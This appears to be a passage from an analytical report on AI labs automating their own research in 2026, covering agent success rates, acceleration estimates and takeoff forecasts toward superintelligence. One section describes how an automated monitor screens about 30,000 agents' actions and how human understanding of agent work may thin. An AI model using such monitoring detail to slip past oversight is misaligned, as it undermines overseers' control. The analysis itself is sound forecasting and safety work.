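Some of the supporting evidence doesn't depend on a classifier. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, which fits reports from OpenAI's staff that agents are very good at such troubleshooting. One team stopped holding the sessions to focus on other improvements. Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company had much more computing power by then. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures.

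### What the agents could do by October

According to OpenAI's November update, the success rate of agents working on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates vary widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from its report, as covered in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and, on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

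| Work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication in general | 69% |
| Analysis in general | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

These rates don't compare equally hard tasks, which may explain why programming ranks near the bottom even though most forecasters expect AI to automate coding before analysis. Researchers may give agents their hardest programming and their easiest analysis, and failed code is easier to notice than an analysis that misses the point. OpenAI warns that its staff may also have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, so better models may not account for all of the increase since March.

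The rates look much worse if the work has to be reliable. Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts for unclear requests and faulty tools. He estimates that benchmark trends would predict tasks 33 times as long, or almost nine hours. An agent that usually fails at a day's work can still be useful, because a researcher can start several attempts at once. But someone then has to check which one worked, and TechRadar reports that work can look finished and still contain errors that take people a lot of effort to correct.

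OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from. According to iXBT, they mostly credited people. Researchers who worked on safety and on post-training, the later training stages that shape a model's behavior, attributed all the main ideas to people. Some who worked on pre-training, the long first stage of training, had developed ideas together with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Staff still thought they were better than AI at choosing promising directions, though one doubted this would last long.

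The same update contains an unusual measure of what the agents are worth. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 people without them, agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive. METR's earlier guess was that researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of AI progress. If the same relationship holds for smaller gains, the pace rises by a factor of

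2^(ln 1.67 / ln 3.5) ≈ 1.3

This assumes that the staff would otherwise have no agents, and people may be poor judges of such a trade. Still, the result is modest, and so is the gain OpenAI measures in its models. They have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. That is only about 17% faster than the trend since late 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year. Agents' running time had risen to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher by then, so a very large rise in AI labor accompanied a much smaller change in the pace of progress.

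### How Claude came to "lead" 26% of the work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, uses Epoch AI's scale, with the levels labeled AL0 to AL5, and calls AL4 "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3. None had reached AL5, where an AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without a person.

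Anthropic began with about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), it grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them in the most specific tier. Claude then investigated how Anthropic's staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

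Using Claude to rate Claude makes the index easy to repeat but makes errors hard to find. The separate rater can catch mistakes in the first model's reasoning, but both models may miss the same errors. For example, both might accept an agent's confident summary as proof that it finished the task. Written records may also include everything an agent did but leave out a conversation in which a researcher rejected the first three plans. Having people independently rate a sample of the tasks would show how much these problems affect the ratings.

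Claude may have improved less suddenly than the rise from under 1% to 26% suggests. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a small improvement could have moved them all to AL4. The index is also hard to convert into a research speedup. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads once took 26% of the researchers' time and now take none. By Amdahl's law, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Supervision takes time, so the real gain from these tasks would be smaller, though Claude also saves time on the AL3 tasks.

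Supervision can also involve very little human attention. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any moment on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent could take it. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person. These are safety checks, and the researchers who assign the tasks also look at the results. But a company could still meet the definition of AL4 while its staff understood less and less of what their agents did.

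Anthropic's most widely reported figure is that Claude writes over 80% of the company's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company found human code review had become the bottleneck and called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. A line of code counts toward the 80% whether a person described every function in detail or asked for a whole system in one sentence. AL4 requires something closer to the one-sentence request, which helps explain how Claude could write most of the code but lead only a quarter of the work.

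Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the essay that announced the figure, also cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is a useful skill for an intern, but someone else has already chosen the question and designed the experiment.

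### A doubling in the pace of progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that a company reaches when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In principle, this avoids having to define a researcher's job, because any combination of people and AI counts if it produces the acceleration.

Estimates have moved toward that threshold. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz. Its estimate in the card for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated about 1.9, partly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

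On November 10, Anthropic announced in a prospectus for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged, though not with certainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research.

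Declaring the threshold early makes sense in a safety policy, since precautions should be ready before the danger arrives. But the announcement is then partly a forecast, so someone who predicted that AI would double Anthropic's pace by November 2026 can't use it as proof.

The test also requires working out how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI's share stayed at the 80% that METR guesses, Anthropic's total pace would have to reach

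1 + 1/0.8 = 2.25

times its old level before AI alone had doubled it. AI's contribution so far comes to only the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. Yet Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, read the report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company already appeared to have crossed the line. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the organization also found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed their early-warning threshold. With estimates this uncertain, the difference between 1.7 and 2 is too small to settle the matter.

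Other causes are hard to rule out. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't establish how much AI contributed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but training compute is only part of that spending.

The estimate also depends on the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores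 understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR had better access than most outsiders get. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about fifteen interviews, and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. But besides the analysis of bottlenecks, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

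The interviews suggest that a company can come close to doubling its pace without an automated researcher. Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. If the estimate were right, making individual workers 12 times as productive would have at most doubled the company's pace, which would imply severe bottlenecks elsewhere.

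### Google DeepMind: similar code, less acceleration

The share of code written by AI reveals little about how much AI speeds up research, as Google DeepMind's figures show. In October 2026, the company published a safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, which *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), another iXBT article, describes in detail. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, almost as much as at Anthropic. But the company had found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, based largely on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists.

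DeepMind also tracks the share of proposed code changes that its staff delegate entirely to an agent. This share rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, while about 88% of changes still needed human editing. An internal index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, about 30% faster than the earlier 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to greater investment and computing power.

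Google's leaders have made bolder claims about the same period. Co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was entering a path of recursive self-improvement because Gemini was helping to build the next Gemini. At the end of November, DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu attributed its faster model development to advances in recursive self-improvement, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. Brin's claim requires only that AI help with the work, so it could be true even if the October report was right that the work had not become measurably faster. Kavukcuoglu's claim is about speed, so it conflicts more directly with the report, unless AI's effect grew in the weeks after the report.

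### Beside the superhuman coder and researcher

The companies' definitions leave out much of what AI 2027 specifies for its milestones.

| Definition | Who chooses the research | How good the AI must be | Speed or numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's intern | People | Able to do well-defined tasks, some of which take a skilled researcher days | Unspecified |
| OpenAI's automated researcher | Unspecified | Able to advance deep learning and alignment under supervision | Unspecified |
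| Anthropic's AL4 | People make a high-level request | Able to complete most of the task | Unspecified |
| Anthropic's doubling | Anyone | Unspecified | AI doubles the overall pace of progress |
| Superhuman coder | People | As good as the company's best coder | 30 times as fast, with 30 agents per human researcher |
| Superhuman researcher | AI | As good as the best human researcher | The same |

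OpenAI's intern is much weaker than a superhuman coder, which must match the company's best coder even on projects that last months. But the intern could also do work outside a coder's range, since a well-defined research task might involve only analysis and no coding. The 2028 researcher covers roughly the same work as the superhuman researcher, but an AI as good as an average researcher could meet OpenAI's description, even if it ran slowly and cost so much that the company could afford only a few copies. Such a system would not supply the labor that drives AI 2027's takeoff.

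Anthropic's doubling could come before or after the superhuman coder, depending on how much the coder speeds up software progress. If half of normal progress comes from growing compute, as AI 2027 assumes, then software progress has to go three times as fast to double the overall pace. AI 2027 gives the superhuman coder a software multiplier of 5, so Anthropic would reach the doubling before it had a superhuman coder. But if the true multiplier is closer to 2, as the inflated estimates in the 2024 survey suggest it might be, a superhuman coder would raise the overall pace by only half, and Anthropic would fall short of the doubling even after automating all of its coding.

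If a laboratory's AI ran every experiment but a person chose which ones to run, the AI would far exceed what OpenAI means by an intern. Anthropic's raters would probably put most of the laboratory's tasks at AL4 or AL5. With such a system, OpenAI could plausibly treat the person's choices as supervision and announce that it had built its automated researcher, but the system would not yet meet AI 2027's definition of one.

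Lifland and colleagues think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development, which is earlier than OpenAI's March 2028 target for a possibly much weaker system. For an October 2026 report, the firm Gladstone AI interviewed specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who also expected recursive self-improvement to begin in earnest within 3 to 12 months. OpenAI chose its date in 2025 and may now expect the system sooner, or it may be allowing for pauses that Lifland and colleagues exclude. Otherwise, either OpenAI's target is too cautious or the forecasters overestimate how fast AI will progress.

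## How much the boundary changes the predicted speed

The forecasts described so far put takeoff anywhere from about a year to roughly a decade. They also time very different things.

| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | What AI takes over | What stays outside | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Coding, then all software research | New chips, much larger training runs | About 1 year |
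| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Coding, then choosing experiments | Chip research, chip production, the wider economy | 26% chance of under 1 year, 43% of under 3 |
| Example by Chan and colleagues | AI does all AI research | Software progress ten times as fast | All software research | Limits on chips and data | About 17 months |
| Davidson's 2023 model | AI can do 20% of cognitive work | AI can do all of it | Research on software and chips, and other cognitive work | Physical work, slow adoption | About 3 years |
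| GATE | No research milestone | No research milestone | All of the economy's tasks | Direct feedback from software to research | Roughly a decade for most of the gains |
| Metaculus | Weak AGI | Superintelligence | Unspecified | Unspecified | 32.6 months |
| OpenAI's targets | Research intern, September 2026 | Automated researcher, March 2028 | Research under human supervision | Human priorities and approval | 18 months |

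These durations aren't directly comparable because they cover different stages of automation. OpenAI's 18 months run between two systems that could both be much weaker than those in AI 2027, so the longer duration doesn't necessarily mean slower progress than AI 2027's one year. Davidson's three years include a long period in which people still do most of the research, while the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' example include no such period.

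The closest match is between AI 2027 and the example from Chan and colleagues. Both include a period that begins with full automation, keeps the chips fixed and ends with a tenfold rise in speed. That period lasts under four months in AI 2027 and 17 months in the example. But Chan and colleagues start from today's pace and measure the rise against it, while AI 2027 starts from a progress multiplier of 25 and measures the rise against what people could achieve at the time.

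A boundary can change a predicted duration in three ways. It sets when the measured period starts and ends. It can leave slow steps out of the research loop, so that they no longer delay it. It also determines whether better software speeds up research directly or only after revenue from the software has paid for chips.

### Where the clock starts

AI 2027 is the easiest forecast to break down, because Kokotajlo and Lifland published how long people alone would need for each step and how much AI would speed them up. A step that would take people H years takes (H/m) × (1 − m/M) / ln(M/m) years as the multiplier climbs from m to M. H/m is the time the step would take if the multiplier stayed at m, and the remaining factor shortens that time to account for the AI's improvement. The step from coder to researcher would take people alone four years. It would take 0.8 years at a constant multiplier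 of 5, and the multiplier's rise to 25 halves that. The three steps together take 0.85 years, or about ten months.

Measuring from the superhuman researcher would shorten the predicted takeoff to five and a half months. Starting earlier has a larger effect, because AI speeds up research less at that stage. If a forecaster starts from a weaker coder, with a multiplier of 2 and two years of human research short of the superhuman coder, those two years add eight months to the takeoff. The last 95 years of research take only two months.

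Separately from the choice of boundary, the formula assumes that the multiplier grows by a constant percentage with each unit of research. If the multiplier grew by a constant percentage each month instead, the total would fall from 0.85 years to 0.63.

### One percent of the work at human speed

Now suppose a share s of the work stays at human speed whatever the AI does. A superhuman researcher can by definition do a researcher's whole job, so this work would have to come from outside the job, and might be human approval of each experiment or data that only people can supply. Reducing each multiplier by Amdahl's law and putting the results into the formula gives the times below, in years. They are an illustration and do not appear in AI 2027.

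| Share at human speed | Coder to researcher | Researcher to superintelligent researcher | Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.53 | 1.15 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 2.26 | 9.69 | 12.8 |

If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, the speed multipliers at the four milestones fall from 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 to 3.6, 7.4, 9.7 and just under 10. Research speeds up little after the second milestone, even though the AI keeps improving.

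The totals are easy to check roughly. Superintelligence in AI 2027 is 118 years of human research away from the superhuman coder, and a share s of each of those years takes as long as ever. One percent of 118 years is 1.2 years, and 10% is 11.8 years, before the AI has done any of the rest. (Applying Amdahl's law continuously, rather than only at the milestones, gives totals of 2.0 and 12.6 years.)

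The choice of end point matters much more when some of the work stays at human speed. If a tenth of it did, takeoff would take twice as long if measured to the superhuman researcher, about ten months instead of five, and fifteen times as long if measured to superintelligence. No company has published a figure for s, the share of work that stays at human speed. The share of code that AI writes can't be used as an estimate of s, because the slow work may involve no code.

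### When better experiments defeat the cap

Kokotajlo and Lifland's answer to Amdahl's law is that a better researcher chooses better experiments. Whether this works depends on what the slow work is attached to. If a person has to approve every experiment, an AI that needs a tenth as many experiments for the same progress also needs a tenth as many approvals. With experiments q times as informative, a multiplier of m becomes

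q / (s + (1 − s)/m)

and its ceiling rises from 1/s to q/s.

AI 2027 gets most of its later acceleration this way, from improving research taste. If the slow work limits only the multiplier of 25, and the later tenfold and eightfold gains multiply the reduced figure, the 12.8 years in the table fall to 2.4. The 2.1 years fall to 1.0, which is close to the result with no slow work.

Better experiments help much less if the slow step is training each new model. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more. The last two steps of AI 2027 together take five and a half months, which leaves time for one such run and most of another, however well the AI chooses its experiments. A company can keep improving a model after its main training run, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear by how much.

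Holding s fixed may also make the predicted takeoff too slow. In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by a set percentage each time the technology improves by 1%. Suppose 10% of the work runs at human speed until the superhuman researcher arrives, but only 1% does at the next milestone and 0.1% at superintelligence. The takeoff then takes 2.3 years instead of 12.8. A forecaster who uses Amdahl's law against a fast takeoff has to argue that some slow work exists now and will remain after AI has become far better than people at research.

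### The same boundary with different returns to research

The returns to software research can change the forecast just as much with the boundary left alone. AI 2027 assumes that reaching the superhuman researcher takes about 15 years' worth of research in total. To multiply the progress multiplier by 10 and then by 8, cumulative research has to grow by factors of

10^(1/r) and 8^(1/r)

In AI 2027, r falls from about 2.8 to 1.56 between the two steps. The next table assumes that r stays constant, the first step still takes 0.4 years, and there is no slow work.

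| r | Years of human research after the superhuman researcher | Calendar years from coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 119 | 1.1 |
| 1.2 | 563 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1,185 | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | About 3,600 | 9.9 |

Every row uses the same milestones and multipliers and holds chips fixed. Lowering r from 2 to 0.8 still makes takeoff nine times as long, almost as large an effect as leaving a tenth of the work at human speed.

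The evidence on r doesn't narrow this down much. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, which would give takeoffs of 2.6 to 1.1 years. The 90% intervals around those estimates run from 0.38 to 3.2. The estimates also use a different measure of progress from AI 2027's r, so the two aren't exactly comparable. One weakness of the estimates is that they measure research labor by the number of people who published papers in the area. If researchers in neighboring areas also contributed, and their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimate of r is wrong.

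The two effects also compound. With r at 1.2, there are 567 years of human research between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, so leaving 1% of the work at human speed adds more than five years. Under AI 2027's own assumptions, it adds little more than one year. How much of a disagreement comes from the boundary therefore depends on the forecasters' other assumptions.

### Gains that return through money and hardware

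With GATE's software equation, a 1,000-fold improvement took 20 years when driven by spending and 7.6 years when driven by AI labor. Cunningham and colleagues include both the direct and indirect routes in one model, so their contributions can be compared.

They describe AI progress as a network of links. The strength of a link is the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1%, and the strength of a loop is the product of its links. In the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Other loops run through the money that AI earns, which pays for training compute and data, and for the chips that run experiments and AI researchers. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

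core loop + loops through training compute and data + loops through research compute > 1

after an adjustment to the core and research-compute loops for how much harder algorithms become to improve. Forecasts limited to software on fixed hardware count only the core loop.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate only the core loop, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. They start with a return to research of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year. They also estimate that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. From these figures, they derive a threshold of a 15% rise in research productivity per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

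The estimate of the actual gain comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside the first version of Anthropic's coding agent, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. That gives the core loop a strength of about 0.6, too weak to sustain an acceleration.

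Nine percent per point could easily be too high. The engineers were describing a different model, Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated how much it helped. Engineers' labor is also only one input to research. If labor accounts for a third of research costs, as one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests, making it four times as productive would multiply total research effort by only about 1.6, or 3% per point.

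However, an average over 16 points hides any recent improvement. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent return would be 17% per point, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. Chan and colleagues, who cite their calculation, expect newer systems to be close to the threshold.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9% figure. Cunningham and colleagues assume a threefold annual gain from algorithmic progress, but they also list other estimates. One researcher, counting every stage of training, estimates a tenfold gain, which would lower the threshold to 7%, a level the core loop already exceeds. Another group finds a 1.5-fold gain for small models, which would raise the threshold to 42%. In a METR (2026) note on the research, two of the authors call the calibration "very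 loose" and say that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

Adding the economic loops could also change the answer. If the core loop supplies 0.6, the economic loops have to supply the other 0.4. The loop through training compute could supply that alone if each point on the index brought in about 6% more money for training. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year while the index has been rising by 14 points a year, or about 8% per point. This comparison is rough, because better models explain only part of the revenue growth and much of the companies' spending comes from investors. From the same data, a forecaster who counts only software could conclude that progress will fizzle out, while one who also counts money and chips could conclude that it will accelerate.

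That acceleration would be slower, because someone has to build the chips and the data centers. It would also be easier to interrupt. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Spurts, and progress that stays narrow

A loop that passes the threshold may later fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose computing cost has two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If the parts are equal, cutting that one by a factor of 100 still leaves 50.5% of the total. This is Amdahl's law applied to computing cost instead of researchers' time. Progress speeds up while AI reduces the part it can improve, then stalls because the other part remains.

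Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest that agents will find it much harder to improve pre-training than to get more out of a finished model with better prompts or better software around it. Testing a pre-training change at full scale takes a lot of time and money, whereas an agent can cheaply try one prompt or software change after another. Forecasts that treat software progress as a single quantity can't represent this difference.

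Uneven progress also makes the choice of endpoint matter. AI could become extremely good at finding better algorithms without improving as quickly at work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to such abilities is more likely in the near term than a general one. It might take AI past AI 2027's superintelligent researcher but leave it well short of superintelligence, which requires the same superiority over humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect research skills to transfer to other fields, so they forecast only two months between the two milestones.

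### How far can researchers replace chips?

Adding experiment compute to the AI Futures Model delayed its predicted date for a superhuman coder by about a year, but the effect on takeoff could be far larger. That effect depends on whether a company with plenty of researchers can use them to make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from AI companies' past choices.

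Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If chips can easily do the work of researchers, companies should have responded by using far more computing per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated the equation

ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

with 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. Above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Below 1, the shortage eventually stops research effort from growing, however many researchers there are.

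The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips was 2.58, which suggests that each can easily replace the other. But researchers may need to test ideas on models close in size to the best current ones, and those models keep growing. The second version therefore replaces the compute input with the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute needed to train a frontier model. The estimate then fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

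The difference between the two estimates is enormous for a company that automates its research. AI 2027's superhuman researcher supplies 900 times the labor of the human staff. If labor is a third of research costs at the start and the number of chips stays fixed, research effort would rise by these factors:

| σ | With 900 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (first version) | 157 | No limit |
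| 1 | 9.7 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 (second version) | 1 | 1 |

AI 2027 gives its superhuman researcher a multiplier of 25, or 10 without the factor of 2.5 for matching the best employee. That is close to the result for a σ of 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ. The starting share of a third is a rough assumption, but the median answers in OpenAI's staff survey give it some support. If, as those answers suggest, losing 40% of a team's headcount is as bad as losing 30% of its compute, labor has about 40% of the weight and compute about 60%.

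Whitfill and Wu find that, with σ below 1, a software-only explosion requires ideas to become *easier* to find as algorithms improve. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to cause an explosion. Better algorithms don't solve the problem in their second version either, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training a larger frontier model by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. This assumes that the company keeps enlarging its models to match. If it kept its best model the same size, it could use the saved compute to run more experiments.

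It is hard to say which estimate to believe. The first version has better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of frontier training runs should not have changed the result, and it changed it completely. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. The two reports may define training differently, and an error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant. If the ratio changed, the second version is affected more, because it needs to measure the number of frontier experiments but treats that number as constant.

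Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They also describe an extreme case in which σ would hardly matter. If new algorithms only help in larger training runs, a company with a fixed number of chips could discover excellent algorithms but not benefit from them until it had more computing power. Some past improvements helped large models much more than small ones, though this may be because researchers were looking for methods that suited the larger models they expected to train.

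An AI company could learn more by randomly giving some teams extra researchers and others extra chips, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest lowering the cost by using AI labor instead of extra researchers. The cheapest option they suggest is asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
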